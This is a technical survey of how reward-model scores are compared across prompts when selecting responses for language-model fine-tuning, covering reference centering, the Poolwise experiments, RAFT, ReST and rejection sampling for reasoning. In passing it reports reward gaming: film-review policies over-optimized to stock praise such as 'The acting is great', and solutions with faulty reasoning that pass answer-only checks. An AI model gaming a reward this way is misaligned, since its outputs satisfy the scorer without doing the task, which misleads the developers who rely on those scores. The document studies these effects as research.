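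$$u(x, y) = \frac{1}{m}\,\#\{\,j : r(x, y'_j) < r(x, y)\,\}$$

For a Bradley–Terry model, a third option is the average predicted chance that people would prefer the response to a reference:

$$w(x, y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \sigma\big(r(x, y) - r(x, y'_j)\big)$$

Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change any of the three, so preference labels comparing responses to the same prompt are enough to determine them. The following example uses four references per prompt.

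| | Thank-you note | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the references | 4.6, 5.0, 5.4, 5.8 | −4, 0, 2, 2 |
| Score of the new response | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Centered score | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Quantile | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Predicted chance of winning | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The note scores higher than the proof on raw score, quantile and predicted chance of winning, but lower after centering. One very bad reference lowers the proof's baseline a lot, but counts in the quantile as only one response beaten. Doubling every score for the proof, including those of its references, raises its centered score to 2 but leaves its quantile at 0.50. Quantiles therefore also remove differences in spread between prompts, including those caused by how much labellers agree.

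If the policy being trained writes the references, centering estimates the advantage, and the quantile estimates how often the response would outscore another response from the policy. But if the candidates also come from this policy, their quantiles have nearly the same distribution on every prompt. Each prompt then supplies about the same share of the training set, so global ranking works much like local ranking. Quantiles computed from a few references also produce many ties. With four references, there are only five possible values, and every response that beats all four gets a 1.

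The average of a few references is uncertain. Its standard error is half the within-prompt standard deviation with four references and 29% of it with twelve. The error is the same for all of a prompt's candidates, so it acts as a new, smaller prompt offset. More references reduce the error, but they use compute that developers could have used to generate more candidates.

The main objection is that the result depends on who wrote the references. If another model wrote them, a high centered score means the response is better than that model's usual work. A correct refusal gets a centered score near zero if the reference model also refuses, but it can get a very low one if the reference model complies and the reward model favors detailed answers. Similarly, if the reward model favors length, the baseline is too high for prompts on which the reference model writes overly long responses. Modrzejewski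 and Radzikowski drew their references from two small models, whose responses were two to three times as long as the HelpSteer responses they were meant to calibrate.

Centering removes real differences in quality between responses to different prompts, as well as spurious ones. This is harmless if developers want to measure advantage, which is how much better a response is than the average for its prompt, but wrong if they want to judge all responses by a common standard. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests, centering lowered the rated helpfulness of the selected responses.

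Developers can avoid generating references by training a network to estimate the baseline. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add a second output to the reward model that reads only the prompt and predicts a level $C(x)$. During training, they add this term to the Bradley–Terry loss, multiplied by a small weight:

$$\big(r(x, y_w) - C(x)\big)^2 + \big(r(x, y_l) - C(x)\big)^2$$

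The term is smallest when $C(x)$ equals the average score of the two labelled responses. The developers then use $r(x,y) - C(x)$ as the reward, which takes almost no extra computation.

Wang and colleagues want to correct more than a constant offset in the scores. If the training responses to one kind of prompt are all academic papers, the reward model may learn to score that format higher, even when a user asks for a short brief. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model scores a technical article higher than an actual advertisement (−3.01 versus −3.15). With their method, the advertisement scores higher (−4.19 versus −5.76).

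The additional loss term, which changes how the network scores responses, must have caused that reversal, because subtracting $C(x)$ lowers both scores by the same amount and can't change their order. The example is therefore evidence for a better local ranking, not for better comparisons across prompts.

To compare rewards across prompts, the method assumes that different kinds of prompt should have similar average rewards after the correction. The policy therefore doesn't get higher scores on thank-you notes just because it is better at them than at proofs. The corrected score measures advantage over the labelled responses in the training data, not over the current policy. As the policy improves, this baseline falls behind, perhaps faster on some prompts than on others.

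A baseline that follows the current policy has to predict how that policy will score. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) show in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* that a linear model can partly do this from an embedding of the prompt alone. They sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from five language models, averaged the rewards, then fitted the linear model on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. With one of their three reward models, the predictions explained between 46% and 59% of the variation in average reward, depending on the language model. Within single categories, such as mathematics or coding, the predictions explained 19% to 50%.

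Subtracting such a prediction would require no reference responses at selection time, but it would leave about half of the variation between prompts. The language model's average also changes as it trains, so developers would have to refit the predictor.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues are surprised that prediction works at all, since a Bradley–Terry loss leaves each prompt's average score undetermined. They speculate that training reward models on many prompts with only a few responses each may push them towards a single scale that generalizes. Responses that get low scores on any prompt, such as refusals, might also give the prompts a common reference point.

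Neither explanation would make the predicted levels a measure of quality. A reward model that added 5 points to the score of every answer about cooking, for no good reason, would have very predictable averages. Hasanaliyev and colleagues used the predictions to send each prompt to the language model with the highest expected reward, and this worked better than choosing by average performance in the prompt's category. That result doesn't rule out such an error, because routing compares language models on the same prompt, so the 5 points would cancel there too.

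## Experiments on selecting responses across prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed Poolwise to test whether score levels reflect quality. The protocol evaluates reward models by the responses they select from a pool.

### The protocol

The researchers score every response in a pool with a reward model and keep the top 30%, which is the selection step of global ranking with a retention rate of 0.3. They then average the quality of the kept responses, using labels that don't come from the reward model, such as human ratings. They separately report within-prompt accuracy, which is how often the reward model gives the higher score to the better-rated of two responses to the same prompt.

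The main pool comes from the HelpSteer validation set and has 378 prompts with four responses each. The top 30% is 454 of the 1,512 responses. About 200 annotators in the United States rated the responses for *HelpSteer* (2023), and each response in this pool has one annotator's helpfulness rating, from 0 to 4. Random selection gives a mean rating of 2.83. Keeping the 454 highest-rated responses gives 3.73, the maximum possible. Because single ratings contain errors, some of those responses are there by luck, so even a perfect judge of quality would select responses with a mean rating below 3.73.

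A reward model can fall short of the upper bound because it takes too many responses from the wrong prompts, or because it puts the wrong response first within a prompt. To separate the two, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski keep the model's order within each prompt and find the best possible result from changing only how many responses each prompt contributes. They call the gap between the actual result and this best result "allocation headroom", and the remaining gap to the upper bound "ordering headroom".

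In the earlier example with an offset of 3 on prompt A, global ranking kept two responses to A with a mean quality of 0.75. Giving both places to B, without changing the order of responses within either prompt, raises the mean to 1.3, the highest possible. The allocation headroom is therefore 0.55 and the ordering headroom is zero. Prompt offsets can affect only how places are allocated between prompts.

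On HelpSteer, the six main reward models had allocation headroom of 0.36 to 0.48 rating points and ordering headroom of only 0.035 to 0.055. Ordering headroom understates the models' ordering errors, because the best allocation uses the ratings themselves and can avoid prompts on which the model put the wrong response first. In a comparison of nine models on half of the prompts, even the most accurate one misordered about a quarter of the pairs of responses with different ratings.

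### Selection with and without prompt levels

The six main reward models have seven to eight billion parameters each. Ranking the HelpSteer pool by their raw scores gave kept sets with mean ratings of 3.20 to 3.33. Reference centering, with twelve separately generated responses per prompt as the baseline, lowered the mean rating of the kept set for all six models, even though it does not change the order of responses within any prompt.

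| Reward model | Training labels | Mean rating, raw scores | Change after centering | Kept responses replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Preferences | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Preferences | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% |
| Tulu 3 8B | Preferences | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% |
| ArmoRM 8B | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% |
| URM 8B | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% |
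| DPA 7B | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% |

For the first model, centering replaced half of the kept responses. The new responses had a mean rating of 2.65, which was 0.66 lower than the 3.31 of those they replaced, so the overall mean fell by 0.33. Across the six models, the third of prompts with the best-rated responses lost between 29 and 102 of the 454 places, and the third with the worst-rated responses gained between 28 and 91.

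The loss appeared at every retention rate from 10% to 70%. The researchers also tried subtracting only part of the baseline, choosing the fraction on one half of the prompts and testing it on the other. The best fraction was zero in every case but one, where it was 10%. Centering also lowered the results by 0.165 for the reward model that Peng and colleagues trained on users' satisfaction, and by 0.098 and 0.215 for two Claude models used as judges.

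Centering lowered the ratings most for two models trained on preference pairs, the kind for which Dong and colleagues called comparisons across prompts meaningless. If the score levels of these models had no relation to quality, removing them should not have lowered the ratings so much. However, centering also favors prompts on which the reference responses scored badly. The first Skywork model's centered selection had a mean rating of 2.94, only 0.11 above random selection, so the baseline probably lowered the ratings beyond the effect of removing the score level.

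Modrzejewski and Radzikowski isolated the prompt level by fitting a predictor that used only the reward model's average score for the prompt's reference responses, not the candidate's own score. The predictor gave all four candidates for a prompt the same prediction, so it could not benefit from ranking them against each other. It selected responses with mean ratings of 3.02 to 3.15 across the six models, compared with 2.83 for random selection.

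For the two Skywork models, selecting by level alone gave mean helpfulness ratings of 3.05 and 3.15, while selecting by centered scores gave 2.94 and 2.95 in the same test. Preference labels had left these levels undetermined, but on this dataset the levels predicted rated helpfulness better than the centered scores did. This is the study's strongest evidence against calling comparisons of rewards across prompts meaningless.

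The score levels are still only a rough guide. The researchers split each prompt's four responses in half and compared the model's average score on one half with the average human rating on the other. Across prompts, the correlations were between 0.22 and 0.31. The average human ratings for the two halves had a correlation of only 0.38, so the ratings limit how high the model's correlations can be.

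Some of the models may also have seen these ratings in training. ArmoRM and DPA have documented exposure to HelpSteer, and the data pool for the first Skywork model included it. But centering also lowered the results of Tulu 3 and the other Skywork model, whose documentation lists no use of HelpSteer.

### News summaries and checkable instructions

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated the centering test on two other kinds of task. One used RoSE, a dataset of news articles with summaries from several systems. They took 500 articles with eight summaries each and measured quality by the fraction of key facts that a summary included. Centering lowered this fraction for five of the six models, by as much as 0.052, and for four of those five the 95% interval for the change was entirely below zero. For the sixth model, ArmoRM, the fraction rose by 0.003, too little to distinguish from no change.

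IFEval consists of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on length. The researchers generated six responses to each prompt. With centering, the share of kept responses that followed the instructions fell by 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points, a clear loss for all six models. Because a program judged the responses, a lenient or strict rater can't explain this result.

But the IFEval result also shows that a selection can score well without being useful for training. On 218 prompts, all six responses passed the check, which gave 1,308 passing responses for the 974 places in the kept set. A reward model could therefore get a perfect result just by scoring responses to these easy prompts highest. If the policy being trained had written those responses, fine-tuning on them would teach it little.

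### Training with correct, permuted or omitted averages

Centering changes a reward model's scores after training. To test the effect of training labels directly, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of a reward model on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. All three learned from the differences between ratings within a prompt. The first also learned to match each prompt's average rating, the second learned to match shuffled averages taken from other prompts, and the third had no target for the average.

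The shuffled version is a control. If any target for the level helped, perhaps by making training more stable, the shuffled averages would work as well as the correct ones. The researchers trained each version five times from different random seeds, at two model sizes, and tested it on 1,123 other prompts. Random selection from this pool gives 2.85, and the upper bound is 3.81.

| Model size | Target for the prompt's average | Within-prompt accuracy | Mean rating of kept responses |
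|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| 1.7 billion | Shuffled | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| 1.7 billion | None | 76.1% | 3.226 |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 73.4% | 3.297 |
| 0.6 billion | Shuffled | 73.7% | 3.175 |
| 0.6 billion | None | 74.2% | 3.202 |

The version with correct averages selected the best-rated responses at both sizes and with every seed, leading the other versions by 0.095 to 0.122 points. The version with no target had the highest within-prompt accuracy at both sizes but selected worse responses, so a developer who used within-prompt accuracy to choose a model for global ranking would have chosen the wrong one.

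All three versions used the training settings that the researchers had tuned for regression on the correct ratings. This may have favored that version slightly, but it is unlikely to explain its lead, because that lead appeared in the pooled selection but not in within-prompt accuracy.

In a related experiment, they trained models on 6,667 preference pairs from HelpSteer2 and tested them on HelpSteer. This time they included a separately tuned model with a Bradley–Terry loss. At 1.7 billion parameters, regression with correct averages selected a set with a mean rating of 3.222, compared with 3.042 for the Bradley–Terry model. When they took the best of the four responses to each prompt, regression's mean rating was only 0.016 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.021 to 0.055. The choice of loss therefore had a large effect on global ranking but no detectable effect on local ranking.

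### Local and global ranking on the same responses

Results in the appendix to *Poolwise* also allow a direct comparison of the two rules. The researchers split the HelpSteer prompts in half to find the best way to choose among nine scoring models. For the chosen models, they list the mean rating of each prompt's best-of-four response and the mean rating of the top 30% of the pool.

| Reward model and prompts | Local ranking (keeps 25%) | Global ranking (keeps 30%) |
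|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, all prompts in one half | 3.238 | 3.401 |
| ArmoRM, same half without tied prompts | 3.226 | 3.277 |
| DPA, other half without tied prompts | 3.210 | 3.278 |

Global ranking selected better-rated responses in all three comparisons. It also kept a larger fraction of the pool, which normally lowers the average rating, so its lead would probably be larger if the fractions were equal.

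Much of ArmoRM's lead came from tied prompts, the 57 of the 378 whose four responses all have the same rating. Local ranking has to keep one response to each tied prompt, whatever its rating, while global ranking can keep all four where the rating is high and none where it is low. Without the tied prompts, ArmoRM's lead falls from 0.163 to 0.051. The tied prompts matter if developers want a dataset of good responses, but much less if they want to improve the policy that wrote the responses.

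The comparison is also small, with only about 190 prompts in each half, and the researchers give no margin of error for the difference between the two rules. ArmoRM and DPA both learned from ratings and have documented exposure to HelpSteer, so their scores are more likely than most to be comparable across these prompts. The comparison supports global ranking with reward models like these, but it does not cover models trained only on preference pairs.

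### How much scores vary between prompts

In the earlier model with normally distributed scores, a high between-prompt share reduces the advantage of the responses that global ranking keeps. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured this share for reward models and for human ratings of the same responses.

| Dataset | Scoring models | Human helpfulness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.45 to 0.65 (eighteen models) | 0.26 |
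| HelpSteer2 | 0.34 to 0.64 (six main models) | −0.01 |

The small negative figure is an estimate of a share close to zero. On both datasets, the models' scores varied between prompts much more than the human ratings did. There are two reasons not to treat this difference as the spurious part of the score level.

One possible explanation is noise in the ratings. An annotator's random errors add variation within prompts, which lowers the human share. Correcting for this raises the HelpSteer figure from 0.26 to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable a single rating is. Reward models have much less random error, and rewording the prompt hardly changes their scores. Noise could therefore account for much of the gap on HelpSteer.

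Noise can't explain the result on HelpSteer2, where the share stays near zero after the correction. The side-by-side rating procedure may be responsible, and the verbosity ratings fit this explanation. Some prompts surely call for wordier answers than others, yet the between-prompt share of verbosity ratings is about zero in HelpSteer2's training set, compared with 0.46 in HelpSteer's. However, complexity ratings have a share of 0.64 in HelpSteer2, so the annotators can't have judged everything relative to the other response.

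This uncertainty affects other tests on HelpSteer2. When the researchers split its single-turn prompts by length, all seventeen models gave lower average scores to responses to the longer half, by between 0.02 and 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings hardly differed between the halves. The models may be biased against long prompts, but long prompts may also be harder to answer well, and annotators who compared two responses to the same prompt might not have recorded that.

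The researchers also replaced every prompt with the same instruction, such as "Please respond.", and scored the responses again. Scores for responses to the same original prompt still clustered together, presumably because the responses share a topic and a format. But on HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating fell to between −0.03 and 0.15, from between 0.40 and 0.58 with the original prompts. Scores can therefore vary a lot between prompts without being a good measure of quality.

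The between-prompt share is a poor way to choose a reward model for global ranking, because applying an increasing function to all the scores can change the share without changing which responses are selected. Among the nine models compared, neither the one with the lowest share nor the one with the highest accuracy on RewardBench selected the responses with the highest mean rating.

### Fixed thresholds across datasets

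Keeping the top 30% of a pool of responses only requires scores to be comparable within that pool. Peng and colleagues describe a more demanding use, in which developers use a single score threshold to filter out unacceptable responses to any request. To test whether such a threshold transfers, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set one that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer, then applied it to other data.

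On the other half of HelpSteer, the threshold kept 26% to 35% of responses, depending on the reward model. On HelpSteer2, it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. A developer who expected to keep 30% would have had up to twice as many training examples as planned.

The higher fraction may be appropriate, because HelpSteer2's responses may be better. For those five models, the kept responses had mean ratings of 3.19 to 3.37 on HelpSteer2, similar to those on HelpSteer. However, 3.4% to 8.5% of them were rated below 2, compared with 0.4% to 2.6% on the half of HelpSteer used to set the threshold. The annotators followed different procedures for the two datasets, so equal ratings may not mean equal quality. Developers can control the fraction kept by recalculating the threshold for each pool.

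### Good overall agreement with poor choices within prompts

Conversely, a scorer can agree well with quality labels overall but choose badly among responses to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026) found this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, where GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with an existing dataset's reference labels, which stand in for true quality.

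Across all the responses, the scores and labels correlated at 0.47, which many developers would accept. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both, the correlation fell to 0.27. Choosing the highest-scoring response to each prompt achieved 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would achieve. It found the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about a quarter for random guessing.

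GPT-5's scores and the labels agreed mostly about which prompts had good responses. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the labels. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs of responses to the same prompt were tied, and rescaling the scores can't break such ties. When Landesberg fitted an increasing function from scores to labels for five judges, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but the choices within prompts did not improve.

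All five judges had a lower correlation within prompts than overall. The best, GPT-5.2, achieved 69.4% of the possible improvement, and the worst, Llama-3.3-70B, achieved 18.6%. The gap between the two correlations was smaller on a set of mathematics problems where only 30% of the variation in correctness was between prompts. GPT-5's gap on this set was also proportionally smaller, with correlations of 0.38 overall and 0.30 within prompts.

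With two candidates per prompt, asking the judge to compare the responses directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. With four candidates and a full set of comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 both did worse than when they scored each response separately, although this test covered at most 100 prompts.

Under global ranking, a judge like this could select well-rated responses mainly by recognizing easy prompts. In the earlier normal model, with a between-prompt share of 0.74 and a retention rate of one quarter, global ranking would give the kept responses a mean advantage of about 0.65 within-prompt standard deviations, compared with 1.03 under local ranking, even if every score were accurate. A developer training a policy therefore needs to know how well a judge selects responses within prompts as well as across them.

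### Whether better-rated responses train a better policy

*Poolwise* evaluates a selection by its ratings, but a policy learns from advantages. Raw scores do better on ratings, while centered scores do better on advantages. Across seven reward models on HelpSteer, raw scores had correlations of 0.39 to 0.54 with the human ratings. Centering the scores, by subtracting the average score of the other rated responses to the same prompt, lowered the correlations to between 0.31 and 0.40.

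The result reverses when the target is how far a response's rating exceeds those of the other responses to its prompt. Centered scores had correlations of 0.42 to 0.56 with this target, compared with 0.22 to 0.31 for raw scores. On HelpSteer2, annotators had rated 21% to 27% of the responses kept by raw score below the alternative for the same prompt, compared with 10% to 18% of those kept by centered score. However, the mean rating of the kept set was as high or higher with raw scores.

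It is not yet known which of the two selections trains the better policy. The DPO experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, described earlier, detected no difference between them, although the training had some effect. In the runs that adjusted only a small set of added parameters, the policies correctly distinguished preferred from rejected responses in 66% to 69% of held-out pairs, and at most 7% of their answers were identical to the base model's.

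The main weakness of these experiments was that the judges were unreliable. One judge gave the same verdict in both orders of the answers on 22% to 27% of prompts, and the other on 8% to 12%. Random verdicts would match about half the time, so both judges mostly chose an answer by its position. Averaging over the two orders turns such verdicts into near-ties, which pulls every comparison towards 50%.

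Other studies suggest that the choice of filter may matter less than expected. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compared two ways of filtering response pairs for preference training. The choice made almost no difference to the trained model when 20% or 40% of the pairs were discarded. Discarding 90% sharply reduced performance with both filters.

*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) tested best-of-sample fine-tuning on only the prompts with both successful and failed responses, where selection can favor a success over a failure. The researchers expected this to recover most of GRPO's 8.2-point lead over ordinary best-of-sample fine-tuning. Instead, the resulting policy scored 2.7 points lower than the one trained on the full mix of prompts (95% interval −5.2 to 0), though it scored 1.2 points higher on tasks unlike those in training. Repeating an evaluation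 on another machine could shift scores by up to 2.3 points, so the researchers concluded that the restriction didn't help, but not that it did harm.

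## Rewards checked against a fixed standard

Some rewards apply the same test to every prompt, such as how positive a text sounds or whether a final answer is correct. Labels on individual texts, or an answer key, fix the level of these scores, so the scores for one prompt cannot all be shifted by an arbitrary constant. Global ranking should be safest with such rewards, but the highest scores may still come mostly from prompts on which the policy has little left to learn.

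### Film reviews and the text of the prompt

RAFT's first experiments used rewards of this kind. Dong and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B for one pass over 25,000 film reviews to learn their style. They then gave it the first 64 tokens of a review from the IMDB dataset and had it write another 48. A small classifier based on the language model BERT scored the result for positive sentiment. In each round, RAFT kept the top fifth of the batch by global ranking.

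| Model | Mean sentiment reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.027 | 10.56 |
| Fine-tuned on people's positive reviews | 0.250 | 10.75 |
| PPO | 0.783 | 12.00 |
| RAFT | 0.781 | 10.75 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. RAFT reached the same reward as PPO with less loss of fluency. It also reached a much higher reward than training on the 12,500 positive reviews in the dataset. RAFT and PPO both made the texts somewhat more repetitive.

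The two rewards are so close partly because Dong and colleagues did not try to get the highest possible reward. They read the outputs and judged models with a reward of about 0.8 to be the best. Models with a reward above 1.5 wrote stock phrases such as "The acting is great" whatever the prompt. A common scale can't prevent this, and local ranking would have selected the same phrases, because stock praise scores well after any prompt.

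Global ranking has its own problem if the classifier reads the prompt along with the continuation. Dong and colleagues don't specify which text they gave it, but it probably received both. In the documentation of their released code, OptimalScale describes feeding the input and the output to the reward model, though the first experiments may have used different code. Hugging Face's *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, a tutorial for the software library that supplied RAFT's PPO baseline, does the same. Its code joins the prompt to the continuation, passes the whole text to a classifier, and uses the raw score for "positive" as the reward.

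In the tutorial, "this movie was really bad!!" scores −2.73 and "this movie was really good!!" scores 2.56. Changing one word moves the reward by more than 5 points, and if that word is in the prompt, the policy cannot change it. The tutorial's prompts are at most seven tokens long, which limits the effect, but RAFT's prompts were longer than the continuations.

Suppose that half of the prompts are positive and add 1 to the score, the other half are negative and subtract 1, and each continuation adds a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of about 1.28 then keeps a fifth of the pool. About 39% of the responses to positive prompts score above it, but only 1% of the responses to negative prompts do. Positive prompts therefore supply 97% of the training set, although the policy writes equally positive continuations for both kinds.

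RAFT's examples include prompts with hostile and friendly openings. One is the start of a review that calls a film "absolutely HORRENDOUS", and another is the start of a review that praises a crocodile film. A model not trained with RAFT already continued the crocodile review with "I loved this movie". The policy could learn far more about writing positive text from the hostile opening, but global ranking would take most of its examples from openings like the friendly one.

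Hiding the prompt from the classifier would only partly solve this, because a language model tends to continue a friendly review in a friendly tone. The scores are comparable as measures of how positive a text is, but they don't measure advantage.

### Toxic prompts and reference replies

The April 2023 version of RAFT also describes an experiment on toxic language with GPT-Neo models of 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters. It used the same batch size and retention rate as the experiment on film reviews. Dong and colleagues used only prompts with a toxicity score above 0.3, because these gave more signal for training.

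Suppose nine in ten prompts are harmless and 99% of the responses to them are clean, while only half of the responses to the other prompts are clean. Then about 95% of all clean responses belong to harmless prompts, where the policy rarely produces a toxic response anyway. Ranking the pool by toxicity can't correct this imbalance, because a clean response ranks equally high whether or not its prompt was harmless, so the developers have to choose the prompts before they rank the responses.

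A third experiment, on everyday conversation, used the same settings as the film-review experiment. The reward combined how closely a reply matched the wording of the dataset's reply with whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. The best RAFT model had trained on only 2,560 responses, in ten rounds of 256. Its intent score was 0.489, compared with 0.471 for PPO and 0.437 for the starting model. Its wording score was 0.161, the same as PPO's.

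This reward uses the same formula for every prompt, but the standard is harder to meet for some prompts than for others. "How are you?" has a few usual answers, so a good reply is likely to resemble the reference. But in one of the test conversations, an employer has explained the holiday allowance, and the reference reply is "How about sick days?" The starting model asked whether there was an option for unpaid sick days, which is just as sensible but shares few words with the reference. Global ranking would favor prompts with predictable replies, even if the policy answered all prompts equally well.

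### Thresholds in ReST

Reinforced self-training (ReST), which Gulcehre and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the responses that pass a reward threshold instead of a fixed fraction of them. *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024) describes its two steps. In the Grow step, the policy generates a large dataset of responses. In the Improve step, developers filter the dataset with a scoring function, often a reward model trained on human feedback, and fine-tune the policy on what is left. They can repeat the Improve step on the same dataset, so the policy has to generate fewer responses, and they raise the threshold each time.

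Raising the threshold can change the mix of prompts as well as the quality of the responses. Suppose the responses to one prompt score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the responses to another score 0.3, 0.55 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 keeps three responses to the first prompt and two to the second, while a threshold of 0.65 keeps two to the first and none to the second. If the second prompt is harder, raising the threshold removes the harder prompt from training.

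A later method, *ReST-RL* (2025), uses the beginnings of selected responses as starting points. The policy generates new endings and learns from them by reinforcement learning, so it no longer has to imitate the selected text. This worked better than ordinary GRPO on several coding benchmarks.

### Keeping every correct answer

With a verifiable reward, the natural threshold lies between the rewards for wrong and correct answers. Developers who keep every correct answer are therefore using global selection, even if they sample the same number of responses to each problem and never sort the pool.

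Keeping every correct answer can look like local ranking because correct answers to the same problem tie for the highest reward. Xiong and colleagues describe RAFT as keeping the responses with the highest reward for each problem, so it keeps all the correct ones. If developers also discard problems with no correct answer, this rule selects the same responses as a single threshold for the whole pool.

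Suppose the policy solves an easy problem 90% of the time, a medium one 50% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, and the developers sample eight responses to each. They can expect 7.2, 4 and 0.8 correct responses, respectively. If they keep all the correct responses, the easy problem supplies 60% of the training set and the hard one less than 7%.

| Selection rule | Easy | Medium | Hard | Easy problem's share |
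|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every correct answer | 7.20 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 60% |
| Every correct answer, except from problems with all eight correct | 3.76 | 3.97 | 0.80 | 44% |
| At most two correct answers per problem | 2.00 | 1.96 | 0.76 | 42% |
| At most one correct answer per problem | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 39% |
| Best of eight, with no check that it is correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 33% |

The figures are the expected numbers of responses kept. Only the last rule gives the three problems equal shares, and it does so by accepting wrong answers. All eight responses to the hard problem are wrong with probability $0.9^8$, or 43%, and the rule then keeps one of them for training. Keeping one correct answer per solved problem avoids training on wrong answers, but leaves the hard problem out of the training set 43% of the time.

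A correct answer means the same thing for all three problems, so incomparable scores can't be the cause of the lopsided set. Developers can use comparable scores to identify good responses, but not to determine how many examples of each problem the policy needs.

How much harm the imbalance does depends on what the developers want to maximize. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, argue that equal sampling biases the accepted answers toward easy prompts. They treat the reasoning that the policy writes as a hidden step between the problem and its known answer, and they aim to raise the average logarithm of the pass rate. For a problem with pass rate $p_i$, the gradient is

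$$\nabla \log p_i = \frac{\nabla p_i}{p_i}$$

By the earlier derivation for threshold rules, keeping every correct answer follows the average of $\nabla p_i$ instead, the gradient of ordinary accuracy. Raising a pass rate from 0.1 to 0.2 increases accuracy as much as raising one from 0.8 to 0.9 does, but it increases the logarithm of the pass rate about six times as much.

So for developers who want the highest average accuracy, the 60% share does not bias the expected gradient. If the contrast between right and wrong answers is equally strong on all three problems, the same derivation shows that the easy problem provides 60% of the examples but only 21% of the expected gradient. Most of the training computation still goes into examples that change the model little.

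To follow the logarithm, developers can average the training loss over the correct answers to each problem and then average over problems, as Yao and colleagues do in their formula. Each solved problem then counts equally, however many correct answers it has, so developers don't have to discard any. But when the hard problem has only one correct answer, that answer gets as much weight as seven answers to the easy problem combined, so an odd or lucky solution can have a large effect.

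The check usually covers only the final answer, so it can accept solutions that are correct by luck. A policy that guesses at random passes half of all true-or-false questions but almost no questions whose answer is a large number. STaR, the earlier method for reasoning problems, gives the policy the answer to a hard problem as a hint and asks for the reasoning. In preliminary experiments, Yao and colleagues found that models given the answer often wrote faulty reasoning but still stated the correct result, and the check would accept those responses.

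### Caps and discarded problems

The simplest way to limit easy problems is to cap the number of correct answers each can supply. In the example, a cap of two lowers the easy problem's share from 60% to 42%, and a cap of one lowers it to 39%. A cap of one also shrinks the expected training set from 12 responses to fewer than 3. Neither cap produces more answers to the hard problem.

TRICE, a 2023 method that Yao and colleagues describe, keeps at most one solution to each problem between rounds and replaces it whenever a new sample is correct. If the policy fails to solve a hard problem in later rounds, training can therefore still use the old solution. Yao and colleagues consider this poorly suited to training that relies on fresh samples, because the stored solutions may come from a much earlier policy.

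Developers can instead drop problems whose samples are all correct or all incorrect. With eight samples, the easy and hard problems in the example each have a 43% chance of being dropped in a given round, and the medium one has less than a 1% chance. Fine-tuning on correct answers already excludes problems with no correct samples, so this filter only removes the problems whose samples are all correct from the training set.

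Xiong and colleagues tested this filter in reinforcement learning with their method Reinforce-Rej, which is Reinforce with both kinds of problem removed. They used the same set-up as in their RAFT runs and repeated the comparison on a smaller LLaMA model. The figures are average accuracies on the same three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen, 7 billion | LLaMA, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
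| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Filtering raised Reinforce's accuracy by 2.5 points on one model and 4.3 on the other, bringing it level with GRPO. Based on the separate tests described earlier, most of that gain probably came from removing the all-wrong problems, so the gain is weak evidence that the same filter would help fine-tuning on correct answers. Restricting fine-tuning to problems with mixed results brought no improvement in the 2026 experiment.

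RAFT++ achieves a similar gain while still training only on the best responses, as RAFT does. It corrects for changes in the policy over several updates on one batch, and it stops raising a token's probability once the increase in that batch passes a limit. Without the limit, the correction did worse than plain RAFT. With a looser upper limit, the LLaMA model kept more variety in its responses and did better late in training. Part of the problem that seems to come from the choice of training examples may therefore come from training too hard on them.

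### Spending more samples on hard problems

Caps and filters act after generation, so developers who want more correct answers to hard problems have to sample those problems more often. Yao and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Tong and colleagues in which a fixed model keeps answering each problem until it has produced a set number of correct responses. Four correct answers to each of the three example problems would take about 4.4, 8 and 40 samples. The hard problem would account for about three quarters of these samples.

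GVM-RAFT, the method that Yao and colleagues propose, looks for the best division of a fixed budget. Suppose the developers draw $n_i$ samples for problem $i$, of which about $p_i n_i$ will be correct. The average gradient over a few correct answers is noisy, and Yao and colleagues show that the total variance is at most

$$\sum_i \frac{G_i^2}{p_i\, n_i}$$

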